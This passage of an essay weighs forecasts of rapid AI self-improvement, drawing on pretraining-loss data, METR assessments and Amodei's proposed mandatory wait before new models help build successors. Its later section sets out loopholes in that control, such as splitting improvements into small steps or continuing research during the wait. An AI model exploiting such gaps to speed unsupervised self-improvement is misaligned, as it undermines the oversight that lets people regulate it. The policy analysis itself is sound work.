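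The model has no ceiling on speed because it sets the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments to 1 (ρ = 0). Davidson calculated that a ρ of −0.4 would instead limit software progress to about six times its present speed. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so six years of software progress count as three years of AI progress. A ceiling that low would rule out ten years of AI progress in one year, but would still allow almost three.

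Amodei predicted in 2024 that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speedup. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he still believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. The hypothetical biomedical project with three months of unavoidable waiting could just about achieve a tenfold speedup, since it could never run more than 12 times as fast.

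Serial depth is a bigger problem for this forecast. Rentosertib's final trial and approval should take three to four years, so only two or three such stages can fit in a decade, one after another. Hundreds of drugs could go through trials at the same time, and AI might find many good ones among ideas that researchers could already test. But if a cure depends on what researchers learn from four long trials in sequence, it will miss the deadline unless the trials become shorter.

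Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, look at a later bottleneck, the speed of human and organisational change. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think this bottleneck will limit how fast society is transformed. They accept that clinical trials slow down medicine, then ask whether trials could become faster, for example by testing drugs in computer simulations.

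This is more compatible with Forethought's forecast than it sounds. Forethought estimates how fast AI might improve inside a company whose researchers are all machines, and assumes that the company never pauses to let people catch up. Kapoor and colleagues describe how fast the results would reach everyone else. An intelligence explosion in the moderate sense could happen while hospitals and schools changed at their usual pace. The two mainly disagree about whether AI can automate AI research soon. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and cite the CRUX evaluation, in which experts rejected the agents' papers.

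People's slowness to adopt new technology also delays its benefits more than it protects them from its harms. A hospital has to retrain its staff before it gets much out of a new diagnostic tool, but a cyberattack can succeed without its victim adopting anything.

### Is a ceiling visible in AI research now?

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly each model predicts text it has not seen. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

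So whatever limited OpenAI's pretraining before 2026 was not a permanent ceiling. It is less clear what the acceleration means for AI research as a whole.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came nearly three years later. Someone who looked only at pretraining loss in 2025 would have seen a ceiling, even though the models were improving a great deal in other ways.

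The reverse error is possible now. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that two indices of overall capability show no break matching the one in the loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer outputs. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI tested its models on little data, and that Ord worries the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

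The acceleration may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line shows how fast OpenAI used up a backlog. A laboratory can do this much faster than it can produce new ideas, so the line may be a poor guide to the pace it can keep up.

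Anthropic has since published its own curve, in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and the loss of its models has been falling too. METR thinks that Anthropic's AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, but the evidence is hard for outsiders to judge. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

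The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests that Anthropic's progress may have sped up in late 2025 because the company adopted a training method OpenAI was already using, in which case AI systems that help with research would not be the main cause. On a public index of capability, Anthropic's progress became about twice as fast, as OpenAI's had in 2024 when it introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Each company's progress was roughly linear both before and after its speedup. A feedback loop that kept getting stronger should make progress keep accelerating, and one speedup per company is too little to show that.

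AI also seems to do less in real research than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 times those that OpenAI's AI can complete with 80% success, and 41 times those that Google's can. This would mean that AI research is at an earlier point on the curve than many people think, but we can't infer from it where the curve ends.

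None of these measurements shows a ceiling, but they couldn't rule one out either. Even if growth follows equations that lead to a singularity, a high ceiling can have no visible effect until a few days before the predicted date.

### A ceiling imposed on purpose

People could also create a ceiling. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human involvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

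Such a wait would set a minimum loop time. By Ord's theorem, this rules out only singular growth, and only if the wait applies to every route by which a better model could speed up AI research. The table shows the fastest growth possible if the rest of each round took no time.

| Wait | Most rounds per year | Yearly growth if each round doubles A | Yearly growth if each round multiplies A by 10 |
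|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 67-million-fold | 10^26-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | 64-fold | million-fold |
| 90 days | 4 | 16-fold | 10,000-fold |

Growth could even be super-exponential. Suppose each round takes a 90-day wait, and the first round doubles A, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8, and so on. A then grows 1,024-fold in the first year and 67-million-fold in the second.

At present, the rest of the round takes longer than the wait. According to gw, outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. If a round takes three months and doubles A, A grows 16-fold over the four rounds in a year. Adding a 14-day wait to each round reduces that growth to about 11-fold, and adding a 90-day wait reduces it to fourfold. The wait would matter much more if AI shortened training to a few days, because the wait would then take up nearly the whole round.

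To exclude super-exponential growth as well, a rule would have to limit how much A can rise in each round. A proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, could be used this way. As Kaplan describes it, there would be a series of common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measures, and companies would commit not to cross each one until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. If the limits allowed at most one doubling per 90-day wait, A could grow at most 16-fold a year. But a limit on loss alone would not cover reinforcement learning, and Lorica notes that companies would then have an incentive to get more out of it.

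The wait has gaps too. It applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many improvements that are each too small to count. During the wait, people and older models could continue the research. The company could also use revenue from the new model to buy more chips, unless the law counted this as helping to build the next model.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effect with a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland makes the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about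 two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland welcomes the proposal but wants a longer wait.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) criticizes the 14 days much more harshly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that a runaway process might take six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Lifland's delays are much shorter than that, probably in part because research continues during each wait.
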